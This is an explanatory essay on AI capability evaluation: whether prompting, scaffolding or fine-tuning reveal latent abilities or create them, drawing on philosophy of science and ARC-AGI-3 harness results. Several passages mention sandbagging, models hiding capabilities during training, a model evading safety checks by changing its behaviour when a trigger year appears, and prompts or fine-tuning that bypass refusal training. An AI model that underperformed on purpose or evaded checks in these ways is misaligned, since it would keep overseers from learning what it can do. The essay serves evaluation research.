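# Whether elicitation reveals latent capabilities in trained models

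## What it means to say a model has a hidden capability

A latent capability is one that an AI model has but does not show in ordinary use or standard tests. Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out such a capability, such as a better prompt, repeated attempts, added tools or further training. Developers and government testers use it mainly to find out what a model could do for a skilled user, because everyday behaviour can greatly understate this. People often disagree over whether a success means the procedure revealed an ability or supplied it, and whether a failure means the ability is missing or the tester did not try hard enough to elicit it.

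### Models, prompts and training

Most of the models at issue are large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text. Each is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Every connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by running the network on examples and adjusting them to reduce its errors. A trained model is the network with the resulting weights. Its developers therefore have no specification that lists what it can do, and mostly have to find out by testing it.

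The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how models are trained in stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months of computation, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across billions or trillions of examples. The result is called the base model. Post-training then adapts the base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, each of which pairs an input with the output they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a person or an automatic checker scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write good answers, as supervised fine-tuning does, but it does require a way to recognise them and a model that sometimes produces them.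 "Fine-tuning" on its own means any further training that changes some or all of a trained model's weights, so it covers both methods.

When someone uses a model, they supply a prompt (the input text), and the weights don't change. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of a language model as a function that takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities, picks the next token, adds it to the list, and repeats the cycle until the reply is complete. Picking the token is called sampling. It usually involves chance, so the same weights and prompt can give a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on another.

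Elicitation can intervene at any of these points. A tester may put worked examples in the prompt, draw many samples and keep the best, or wrap the model in scaffolding, which is software that lets it plan over several steps and use tools such as a web browser. Unlike fine-tuning, these methods don't change the model's weights. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes such experiments as designed to "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities, but unlocking an ability is different from enhancing it. Worked examples might unlock an ability, while a Python interpreter, which is also on the Institute's list of techniques, does some of the work itself. The Institute cites research in which elicitation improved results about as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have. A tester who wants to know how dangerous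 a model could be has little reason to separate the two effects, but anyone who claims the model had the ability all along needs to know how much of that gain came from each.

### Capability, performance and propensity

A capability is what a model can reliably do under some conditions, whether or not it normally does it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly defines capabilities in its glossary as what a person or system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Performance is what the model does on a given occasion. A test score records performance, so any statement about capability is an inference from such records.

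The distinction comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. He pointed out that performance does not directly reflect competence, because speakers make false starts, get distracted and change their plans. Harding and Sharadin apply this point to models. They argue that a model that fails under one prompt may succeed under another, just as a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries does not lose the ability in a badly lit room. The analogy is limited, because Chomsky meant a system of rules in the speaker's mind and denied that dispositions to respond could be the subject matter of a serious linguistics. By contrast, *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI capability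 as a disposition, a property defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions.

Propensity is how readily a model does something it can do. For example, developers usually train a chatbot to decline to write hate speech by reinforcement learning on human preferences. Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think that this leaves the ability in place. The training makes few changes to the weights compared with earlier training, a little more fine-tuning easily undoes it, and certain prompts bypass it. On their account, the training mostly changes how often the model tries to write hate speech.

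Voudouris and colleagues propose to separate capability from propensity by experiment. If success falls as the task gets harder, for example as the numbers in a sum get longer, the tester is measuring a capability. If the behaviour varies with incentives in the prompt, such as a hint that somebody is monitoring the exchange or a claim that the request serves a good cause, the tester is measuring a propensity. This method works less well for weapons than for arithmetic because, as they concede, a model might be able to produce a synthesis route for a harmful chemical but never do so in any test that would be ethical to run.

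Not everyone thinks a sharp line can be drawn. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, instead uses a practical definition of a capability as an upper bound on the score that particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. This definition is useful for managing risk, but it doesn't establish what a model can do, since a safe upper bound can be well above any score the model could reach.

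### The cipher example

Suppose a tester gives a language model 100 short messages in cipher and asks it, in a plain prompt, to decode them. It gets 5 right. The tester then adds some solved messages to the top of the prompt, and the model gets 62 right. After the tester fine-tunes it on 1,000 other solved messages, it gets 97 right. It is unclear from these scores what the model could do at the start.

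The model scored 5 with a plain prompt and 97 after being given a thousand solved messages. It may have been able to decode the cipher all along, with the plain prompt failing to elicit that ability, or it may have barely been able to do so until it learned from the solved messages.

The score of 62 doesn't clearly support either account. The same weights produced both the 5 and the 62, so the original model can decode 62 messages in 100 when given worked examples. But the examples carried information that the plain prompt lacked. They may only have made clear which cipher was in use and what an answer should look like, in which case the model already had the skill of decoding. Or they may have contained enough for the model to pick up, on the spot, a method it had not learned in training. In that case, the model already had the ability to learn a cipher from examples, which is also a capability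 but not the one in dispute. The definition also includes the word "reliably", so somebody has to decide whether 62 in 100 is enough.

Harding and Sharadin would attribute the 97 to a second model, because fine-tuning produced new weights, and they treat that model's successes as only indirect evidence about the original. They accept this evidence when the fine-tuning takes very little computation relative to the original training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual measurements do not distinguish a latent capability from an absent one. Both can give identical scores before any fine-tuning, and the score can climb with more data whether the training is surfacing an old ability or teaching a new one. The tester could therefore know all three numbers exactly and still not know what the model could do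 at the start.

### Two errors and two assumptions

Capabilities come in degrees, but treating them as all-or-nothing gives four cases. The model either had the capability before the test or lacked it, and the test either succeeds or fails.

| | Test succeeds | Test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Capability present before the test | Correct result: the model could decode the cipher, and the test brought this out | False negative: the model could decode the cipher, but the prompt did not bring this out |
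| Capability absent before the test | False positive: the model could not decode the cipher until the solved messages taught it | Correct result: the model could not decode the cipher, and the test gave it no help that changed this |

The tester sees whether the model passes the test and has to infer whether it has the capability. A false negative can have a simple cause, such as a prompt that leaves the task unclear. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* lists some less obvious causes: an aversion to harmful tasks that persists in a model trained only to be helpful, a habit of answering as a human would when another strategy would work better, and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. False positives can occur even when elicitation doesn't teach the model the capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a prompt that tells a model to output 57 whatever the question,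 and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add.

People rely on one of two assumptions to get from column to row, often without stating it. The detection assumption is that if the model has the capability, the test will show it. Anyone who concludes from the 5 correct messages that the model cannot decode the cipher makes this assumption about the plain prompt. The prior-presence assumption is that if the model succeeds in the test, it had the capability before the test. Anyone who says that fine-tuning "unlocked" the decoding makes this assumption about training on 1,000 solved messages. Each assumption is about a particular test, so evidence that it holds for one test is not automatically evidence that it holds for another.

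Reducing one of these errors also tends to increase the other, because the more help a tester builds into a procedure, the less likely it is to miss a capability and the more likely it is to create one. Success with the plain prompt would have been good evidence that the model could already decode the cipher, but failure with it is little evidence that the model couldn't. Failure after fine-tuning on 1,000 solved messages would have been strong evidence against the capability, but the model's success doesn't show whether it already had the capability or learned it from the training. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* gives an extreme case, a test of whether a model can evade safety checks by changing its behaviour when the year 2024 appears in the prompt. A model trained directly on that task may easily learn it, and according to the post, even GPT-2, a small language model from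 2019, could probably do so. Developers can guard against this by making the training tasks less like the test tasks. But a model that sandbags only on the test tasks may then keep doing so, because the training never touched that behaviour, and the test would miss a capability the model has.

### Release decisions and what users can draw out

Developers decide whether and how to release a model partly on the basis of capability tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The European Union's AI Code of Practice also addresses this uncertainty. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires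 signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, minimise under-elicitation, and match the capabilities of potential misusers.

Evaluators who match the methods of likely misusers are testing what people can do with a model more than what the model can do itself. Harding and Sharadin point out that a person may be able to decode a cipher by using a model even if the model cannot decode it. In the example, a user who can only send prompts might decode 62 messages out of 100. If the model is "open-weight", meaning that its developer has published the weights for download, a user who fine-tunes it on 1,000 solved messages might decode 97. It doesn't matter to that user whether the fine-tuning revealed the skill or taught it. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) therefore warns that tests based on prompting may miss the worst that open-weight models can do. It argues that developers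 have a stronger case for safety if a dangerous capability fails to appear even after reinforcement learning, though a model that recognised the purpose of the training might conceal what it can do.

How hard to look for a capability then depends on who might misuse the model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* argues that a red team (a group that plays the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers and outclasses the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, but not the whole open-source community. Whether the model already had the capability still has some practical importance, because it affects how much data and computation an attacker needs. Donoway and colleagues observe that a latent capability may take very little of either to bring out, which could put it within reach of people with few resources, whereas teaching the model a new capability presents a higher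 and more predictable barrier.

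## Writing the claim so that evidence could count against it

Testers have to settle what "the model can decode the cipher" means before they can judge whether it is true, and they often skip this step. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, argues that they implicitly treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means for that test. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers tend to settle conflicting claims about capabilities informally. Some present a surprising failure to show that a capability isn't robust, and others dismiss a success as a quirk of the samples in the benchmark (a standard set of test questions).

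### Four meanings of "can"

Let S(M,B) mean that model M reliably succeeds at the task under background conditions B. M is a specific set of weights. B is everything else in the test: the prompt, the sampling method, the tools and the surrounding software. For the cipher, let "reliably" mean at least 90 correct messages in 100. A different threshold would also work, but without one S(M,B) is neither true nor false.

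| What "the model can do it" may mean | Can a finite test prove it? | Can a finite test refute it? | Cipher example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success under one named condition b: S(M,b) | Yes | Yes | If b is the plain prompt, the score of 5 refutes the claim |
| Success under some condition or other: there is a B such that S(M,B) | Yes, by one success | No | The scores of 5 and 62 both fall short, but another prompt might still work |
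| Success under at least one of a stated set: S(M,b₁) or S(M,b₂) or … S(M,bₙ) | Yes, by one success | Yes, by failure under every member | If the set is the plain prompt and the worked examples, the two scores together refute the claim |

The fourth possibility is that the model does not succeed under any condition: for every B, not S(M,B). A single success would refute this. Someone who holds this view would expect the scores of 5 and 62, but those scores don't prove it, because no finite set of tests could.

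The score of 97 comes from the fine-tuned model, M′, so it does not belong in the table. It does support the claim that a tester can fine-tune M into a model that decodes the cipher. That claim is about M, but not about what M does without fine-tuning.

"Prove" and "refute" are used loosely here, since sampling involves chance. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 62 right answers in 100 are compatible with a long-run rate from about 52 to 71 per cent. Rudolf Carnap, in *Testability and Meaning* (1936), pointed out that even "there is a white sheet of paper on this table" can't be completely verified, because an endless number of predictions follow from it. After a few observations we are certain enough for practical purposes, and stop. A tester can get that kind of certainty about a named condition by running more messages, but this doesn't change the "No" in the table, which comes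 from the conditions nobody has tried.

### Why one kind of claim survives every failure

Karl Popper explained this asymmetry with ravens in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). He called "there are white ravens" a strictly existential statement, meaning a claim that something exists, with no limits of place or time. A single white raven verifies it, but no number of black ravens refutes it, because nobody can search the whole world. Its denial, "there are no white ravens", can be refuted by one white raven but not verified by any finite search. Popper observed that scientific laws have the form of such denials. The conservation of energy, for example, amounts to the statement that there is no perpetual motion machine. Laws can be refuted because they rule out something observable, which strictly existential statements do not. He therefore classed strictly existential statements as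 non-empirical, though not meaningless.

"This model can decode the cipher under some condition or other" concerns one particular model, so it isn't strictly existential in Popper's sense. But it is hard to refute for much the same reason, because no one can test every condition, just as no one can search the whole world. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different prompts exactly 100 tokens long, even before counting the choices of tools and sampling method.

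A developer who says a model cannot do something dangerous makes a law-like claim, which one good prompt can overturn. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has elicited as much as possible. One of its examples is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5 per cent of the benchmark's buffer overflows (bugs that let data spill past the memory set aside for it), which the paper treats as a case of under-elicitation.

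Popper considered a counterexample from chemistry, the claim that an element with atomic number 72 exists, which looks both existential and scientific. He replied that attempts to find the element, hafnium, failed until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties. In a later footnote he limited his point to isolated existential statements, since one that belongs to a wider theory can make the theory easier to test. The same holds for claims about models. If the claim is only "Some prompt would make it decode the cipher", a tester doesn't know which prompts to try. A more testable version is "Its training data contained thousands of messages in this cipher, so a prompt that names the cipher will be enough", because a tester can try such a prompt and find that it fails.

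### Claims that mix "all" and "some"

People who work on elicitation also make more general claims, such as "whatever task a model fails at, there is some prompt that would bring success". *Between Analytic and Empirical* (J. W. N. Watkins, 1957) calls statements of this form "all-and-some" statements. Its main example, taken from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is "every substance is soluble in some solvent". Finding a solvent for one substance doesn't show that every other substance has one. Failing to find one for gold doesn't refute the statement either, because one may be found later. No finite set of observations can therefore prove or refute it.

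Watkins compared doctrines that evidence can support but not refute to the belief that a house is haunted. Seeing no ghost doesn't refute the belief, since ghosts are supposedly often invisible, but every rustle counts in its favour. He thought such doctrines still had content. For example, "Every substance has a solvent" rules out the hypothesis that gold is insoluble, and can keep a chemist looking for a solvent. Similarly, a tester who blames every failure on poor elicitation may well find capabilities that others miss, but no result could show that the tester is wrong.

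His remedy was to specify how the two halves are related. "Everybody has a mother" is testable because we know how to trace a particular person's mother, but "everybody has a soul-mate somewhere" is not, because it doesn't specify how to find one. "Every model in this family decodes the cipher when the prompt contains twenty solved messages" is also testable, and a single model that fails would refute it.

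The order of "all" and "some" also matters within a single capability claim. "The model reliably decodes messages" could mean that some single prompt works for nearly all messages, or that for every message there is some prompt that works. The second is trivially true, since the prompt could contain the decoded text and ask the model to repeat it, so only the first is a serious claim about decoding. A tester who writes a new prompt for each message the model fails to decode, and then adds up the successes, has replaced the first claim with the second.

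### Can failures at least make the claim improbable?

Scientists seldom refute anything outright, and a thousand failed prompts would surely make most people doubt that the next one will work. Hempel made a related point in reply to Watkins in *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability* (1958). On Hempel's theory of confirmation, if evidence could confirm a sentence, other evidence could disconfirm it by confirming its negation.

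Watkins had already argued against relying on this, with the example of a mermaid. If she exists somewhere in a region that you can explore completely, the probability that you will see her is 1. If the region is larger and you can explore only a random tenth of it, the probability is 0.1. The probability keeps falling as the region grows, and it is zero if the region has no boundaries. If the claim that she exists gave you no reason to expect to see her, not seeing her isn't evidence against it.

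This argument assumes a random search, but testers don't choose prompts at random. They begin with clear instructions and worked examples because those are the most likely to succeed. If those fail, testers should become less confident that the capability exists, by an amount that depends on how good their methods are at finding capabilities that are present. So failed tests do count as evidence in practice, but only when combined with a belief about which prompts would work if any did, and the bare existence claim doesn't include that belief. Two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the capability exists, because one of them expects the working prompt to be something odd that nobody has thought of. They would do better to include their expectations in the claim, so that each can dispute the other's.

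### What a failed test refutes

Written as conditionals, the detection and prior-presence assumptions license different inferences.

- Detection: if the tester runs the test and the model has the capability, the model succeeds. This licenses the inference from failure to absence, and nothing from success.
- Prior presence: if the tester runs the test and the model succeeds, the model had the capability before the test. This licenses the inference from success to presence, and nothing from failure.

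The detection and prior presence assumptions can each hold without the other. With the prompt that tells the model what answer to give to a sum, detection holds because a model that can add will presumably follow the instruction and pass. But prior presence fails, because a model that cannot add will pass too. With the plain cipher prompt, prior presence is the safer assumption.

A failed test cannot refute a capability claim by itself. The prediction of success depends on two premises, that the model has the capability and that the test would show it. If the model fails, at least one premise is false, but the failure doesn't show which.

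Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, described the same difficulty in optics. F. E. Neumann had proposed that the vibrations in polarised light run parallel to the plane of polarisation. O. Wiener worked out that, if so, a beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should form dark and light bands where it meets the incoming beam. He ran the experiment, found no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. Duhem objected that the prediction also depended on other assumptions, including that brightness depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that a physicist could keep Neumann's proposal by assuming that brightness depends on average potential energy instead.

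The detection assumption in the cipher test combines four smaller ones: that the prompt made the task clear, that the limit on reply length left room for working, that the scoring program recognised correct answers in an unexpected format, and that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose. A score of 5 shows that either the model lacks the capability or at least one of these assumptions is false. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests need the last assumption, because a model that has an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it. Any safety case based on behaviour alone therefore has to assume that the model cooperates.

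Duhem gave no rule for deciding which assumption to drop. Milena Ivanova notes that he left this to scientists' intuition, and that later philosophers have proposed ways to locate the error. But as Joy argues in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* (1979), Duhem's point doesn't imply that one can always save a hypothesis by changing other assumptions. A tester can check some assumptions by running the scoring program on answers known to be correct, or by raising the length limit and trying again. Each check that finds nothing wrong leaves fewer possible causes of the failure. The detection assumption as a whole is harder to check on the model being tested, since that would require already knowing what the model can do.

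### Defining the capability by the test

Defining a capability by its test removes the need for an assumption linking the two, but it can credit things with the capability just because they were never tested. Carnap examined this problem using "soluble in water", defined as "whenever the thing is in water, it dissolves". In standard logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Carnap imagined a wooden match that had never been in water and that he had burnt completely the day before. Under this definition, the match was soluble. Alex Anthony's *Dispositions and modals* gives the similar example of the computer used to type the paper.

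A capability defined as "if the model gets the plain prompt, it decodes the cipher" has the same fault, because every model that has never been given the prompt would have the capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from Harding and Sharadin, on which a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". If we read this "if" in the same way, a model that never tries would also have the capability. The word "would" is there to prevent that reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), philosophers later turned to this kind of "would" statement to analyse dispositions.

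Carnap's own solution was to put the test condition first, in what he called a reduction sentence: if a thing is in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This no longer implies that the match is soluble, but it doesn't imply that the match is insoluble either, because it leaves every untested object undecided.

The corresponding sentence for a model is "if the tester runs the test, then the model has the capability if and only if it succeeds". This combines two conditionals. The first is that if the model succeeds, it has the capability. This becomes the prior-presence assumption when we add that the model had the capability before the test. The second is the detection assumption, that if the model has the capability, it succeeds. The addition to the first conditional matters because a model, unlike a lump of sugar, may gain the capability during the test, for example by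 learning the cipher from the worked examples.

A tester could adopt the sentence as a convention, and Carnap noted that a single sentence of this kind has no factual content. The test could then produce no false negatives, because "capability" would just mean passing it. Defining one property by several tests does make a factual claim, which is that the tests agree. For example, physicists can measure an electric current by the heat it produces, by how far it moves a magnetic needle or by the silver it separates from a solution, and anyone who accepts all three is claiming that they agree. If the threshold in the cipher tests were 50 correct messages instead of 90, the model would lack the capability by the plain prompt and have it by the worked examples, so a tester couldn't keep both tests as definitions of the same capability.

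Carnap also allowed a pair of sentences with different tests for "yes" and "no", which suits models better. For example:

- If the model succeeds with the plain prompt, it has the capability.
- If it fails even after fine-tuning on 1,000 solved messages, it lacks the capability.

This pair uses each assumption where it is most plausible. It leaves undecided the case of a model that fails with the plain prompt and succeeds after fine-tuning, as the model in the example did. That seems right given those two scores. The pair also has factual content, since it implies that no model will pass with the plain prompt and fail after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning that damaged an existing skill would produce that result, and the tester would then have to revise the pair.

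Carnap reduced the number of undecided cases by adding laws. For example, if two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble, then the match is insoluble because other pieces of wood are. *Natural kinds and dispositions* (van Rooij and Schulz, 2019) develops W. V. O. Quine's related idea that a thing that never gets wet can be soluble because it is of the same kind as things that dissolve. Inferring from things of the same kind works well for copies of a model, which have identical weights. It helps less with untried prompts, because no comparable law connects success under one prompt to success under another.

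### A template for a bounded claim

Watkins described a researcher who repeatedly fails to find a cure for a disease. No number of failures would disprove the claim that a cure exists, so it remains an article of faith. The researcher can make the claim testable by adding a limit to the search: "A cure exists that three years' hard research would discover." If three years' hard research then finds no cure, the claim is false.

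Evidence can count against a capability claim if it is written as a bounded existence claim, which can take this form: *using [permitted methods] and no more than [budget], a tester will get [model] to reach [success rate] on [task]*. For the cipher, the blanks might be filled in as follows.

| Part of the claim | Entry for the cipher |
|---|---|
| Model | The original weights, without fine-tuning |
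| Task | Decode 100 new messages in the same cipher; only exact answers count, and the prompt must not contain them |
| Success rate | At least 90 correct, with one prompt for all the messages |
| Permitted methods | Written instructions, up to 20 solved messages in the prompt, and step-by-step working; no outside tools |
| Budget | 200 prompts tried on practice messages, after which the tester runs the best one once on the new messages |

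The score of 62 came from only one prompt, so it doesn't settle this claim. If the tester uses up the budget and the best prompt gets 70, the claim is false. That conclusion doesn't depend on the general detection assumption, because the claim was that success would appear within these limits. It still depends on some of the smaller assumptions, such as that the scoring program works. If the best prompt gets 93, the claim is true whether or not the model had the skill before the test. Saying that it did relies on prior presence again.

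Someone who thinks fine-tuning only unlocks the skill could name "fine-tuning on up to 1,000 solved messages" as the permitted method. The score of 97 already supports that version of the claim. But that version is only about how little training the model needs, and it would be just as true if the training had taught the skill from scratch.

Refuting a bounded claim doesn't refute the unbounded one, since prompt 201 might work. The result can also depend on the tester. If the claim is about "the best 200 prompts the tester can think of" rather than a fixed list, a poor tester could refute it where a better one would have confirmed it. How much these limits matter depends on the risk. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that for misuse, evaluators need to consider only the capabilities that humans can elicit, so a budget matched to the likely misusers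 leaves out little of importance. But a misaligned system, acting on its own with aims its developers did not intend, might use capabilities that no evaluator had found, because a limit on human effort would not limit what it could do.

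## Deciding what is being tested and what counts as success

A bounded claim has to name a model, a task and a success rate. These looked easy to specify for the cipher, but testers who agree on every score can still disagree about whether to credit a score to the trained network or to the software around it, and about whether a right answer came from the skill being tested.

### The weights, the setup or the product

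Nobody can test a model's weights alone, because generating text also requires at least a tokenizer (a program that cuts text into tokens) and a sampling method. Commercial products add hidden instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, and links to other programs. A capability claim can be about the weights, the weights with a particular prompt and tools, or the whole product, and it may be true of one and false of another. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that stops every harmful reply. The product would be unable to produce such replies, but the model inside it would still have the ability.

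Under Harding and Sharadin's rule, a feature may count as part of the model to the extent that testers hold it fixed across all evaluations of that model. Anything testers vary is a background condition. Since testers vary prompts, sampling methods and occasionally tokenizers, Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections). They admit that this is largely a convention. Oddly, the boundary depends on what testers have tried. A sampling method that everyone used would count as part of the model until somebody tried another.

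OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, shows how much a result can depend on what is being tested. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, without instructions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model scored 70.3 per cent on the benchmark's standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both setups and reports scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent for an earlier model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

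| Subject of the claim | What the two scores show about GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| The weights, in whatever setup suits them | They can reach 100 per cent, and the 70.3 doesn't count against this |
| The weights in the standard setup | 70.3 per cent |
| The weights in the adapted setup | 100 per cent |
| A product such as ChatGPT | Neither score measures it directly, because a product has its own instructions, filters and tools |

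Public discussion often leaves out what was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the earlier model, credited "Astra" with the 99.9 per cent and did not mention the setup in the same sentence. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* instead credited the harness, the software that runs a model through a test. But the setup cannot explain the whole score. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retained reasoning and condensed history raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. That is still far below 99.9 per cent, although the two models were tested on different sets of games.

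The effect of one background condition can also depend on another. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In the adapted setup, it stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent. A tester who used only the adapted setup would have concluded that the amount of reasoning hardly matters.

The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2 per cent, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 100 for GPT-6.2. That table doesn't name the setup, but the 100 matches the score on the adapted one. Harding and Sharadin argue that identical conditions can hold different models back by different amounts, so a fair comparison of capabilities tests each model in the conditions where it does best.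 ARC Prize sees a use for both setups. The standard one compares models through the same minimal interface, which ARC Prize thinks should be enough for a future artificial general intelligence, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

If each model is allowed its best setup, testers have to decide how much help is too much. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, who accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every customer if testers report the settings and the cost. He rules out any harness that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. This rule stops testers from building part of the solution into the setup, but it doesn't settle how to describe the results when the model builds the help itself. In a third setup, which allowed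 GPT-6 Astra to run code, the model wrote its own maze solver, and ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

### What counts as doing the task

After choosing the subject, a tester has to decide what counts as doing the task. Harding and Sharadin call this operationalisation. The tester chooses queries, which are situations that give the model an opportunity to use the capability, and sets a success condition for each. In their example, the tester wants to know whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Each vase is a query, and Kevin succeeds if his verdict matches what the tester already knows. If the tester had only Yuan dynasty vases, Kevin's successes would be evidence that he can judge Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike.

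A prompt is one way of wording a query. For addition, a query is a pair of numbers, such as 23 and 34, and success means giving their sum. The tester can word this query as "What is 23 + 34?" or "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", and that choice is a background condition.

The success condition can change a result as much as the setup can. ARC-AGI-3 scores compare the number of actions a model takes with the number human players took, so a score of 70.3 per cent doesn't mean that the model finished 70.3 per cent of the games. A model that finished every game but took more actions than the human players would score below 100 per cent. Harding and Sharadin cite work by Chen and colleagues on GPT-4, which seemed to get worse at a coding task after an update. The apparent decline came from a scoring method that didn't account for a superficial change in how the model formatted its code.

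A benchmark fixes the queries and the scoring method in advance, so different laboratories can compare results. Harding and Sharadin nevertheless reject defining a capability as a good score on a benchmark. Most capabilities have no benchmark, and some, such as writing beautiful poetry, may never have one that people accept. A benchmark can also differ from the intended use. For example, a test on reviews of all kinds of films is only a rough guide to how well a model will sort reviews of romantic comedies into positive and negative.

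### Why reliable success is not enough

Harding and Sharadin set three requirements for any definition of a capability:

- **Reliability.** The more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the capability. They imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could produce any correct answer by luck, but very few claims about its abilities would be true. The threshold depends on the task, since a single success may be enough to cause concern if the task is producing hate speech.
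- **Competence apart from performance.** The definition should allow the capability to stay the same while scores vary with the prompt or the sampling method.
- **No coincidence.** Accidental success is not evidence of a capability, and the definition should explain why and help testers to recognise it.

One simple definition that meets the requirements of reliability and competence is that a model can do a task if and only if it does the task reliably under some set of background conditions. This is a version of what some philosophers call the orthodox analysis, and Harding and Sharadin suggest that most people in machine learning work with it. Under this definition, a claim that a model can do a task has the same form as the unbounded claim "there is a B such that S(M,B)", which no finite set of failures can refute. Harding and Sharadin object that a success can prove such a claim too easily.

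Their example is the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", which lets a model get the sum right without adding. A model that always outputs 57 will get nearly every other sum wrong and so isn't reliable, which is why this one prompt doesn't refute the orthodox analysis. But Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any rule for turning queries into prompts. A tester could work out each sum beforehand and put the answer in the instruction, so that the prompt for 12 and 9 begins "Whatever I ask, output 21". The model would then be right every time, so on the orthodox analysis it would be able to add, even if it could only copy a number.

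Real tests have the same problem in less obvious forms. Kevin might have seen all the vases before and memorised their labels. Or he might be sorting them by how worn they are, if the forgeries happen to be the most worn. Philosophers of dispositions call a related kind of case a mimic, where something other than the disposition produces the behaviour that normally reveals it.

Harding and Sharadin's main example of a shortcut comes from McCoy and colleagues (2019), who studied BERT, an early language model. BERT scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but three simple rules could explain most of its success. One was to answer "yes" whenever the two sentences shared enough words. This rule gives the right answer for "The judge thanked the lawyer, so the judge thanked somebody", but the wrong answer for "The judge thanked the lawyer, so the lawyer thanked the judge".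 McCoy and colleagues wrote new examples on which the rules gave wrong answers, and BERT's performance fell. As an example of memorisation, Harding and Sharadin cite Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

Harding and Sharadin accept that there is a sense of "can" in which a model can obviously do what it has just done, but in that sense a lucky run by UNIFORM would count too. They object to a shortcut only if it would give a different answer from the skill in some possible case. If Kevin had a rule of thumb that was right about every vase, or had memorised every Ming vase in existence, they would say he could detect forgeries. For a particular job, a shortcut may be enough if no case comes up where it and the skill would differ. An auctioneer who only ever handles vases Kevin has memorised could sensibly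 employ him.

### A definition based on trying

To rule out coincidences, Harding and Sharadin add a condition to the orthodox analysis. On their conditional analysis, a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, across queries, it reliably succeeds if it tries. A model counts as "trying" when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at the task. Using this word commits them only to the claim that the explanation predicts what the model would do if the input were different, not to the view that models have intentions.

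This suggests a behavioural test for trying, which has two parts:

- If the tester changes something in the input that matters to the task, the output changes.
- If the tester changes something that doesn't matter to the task, the output stays the same.

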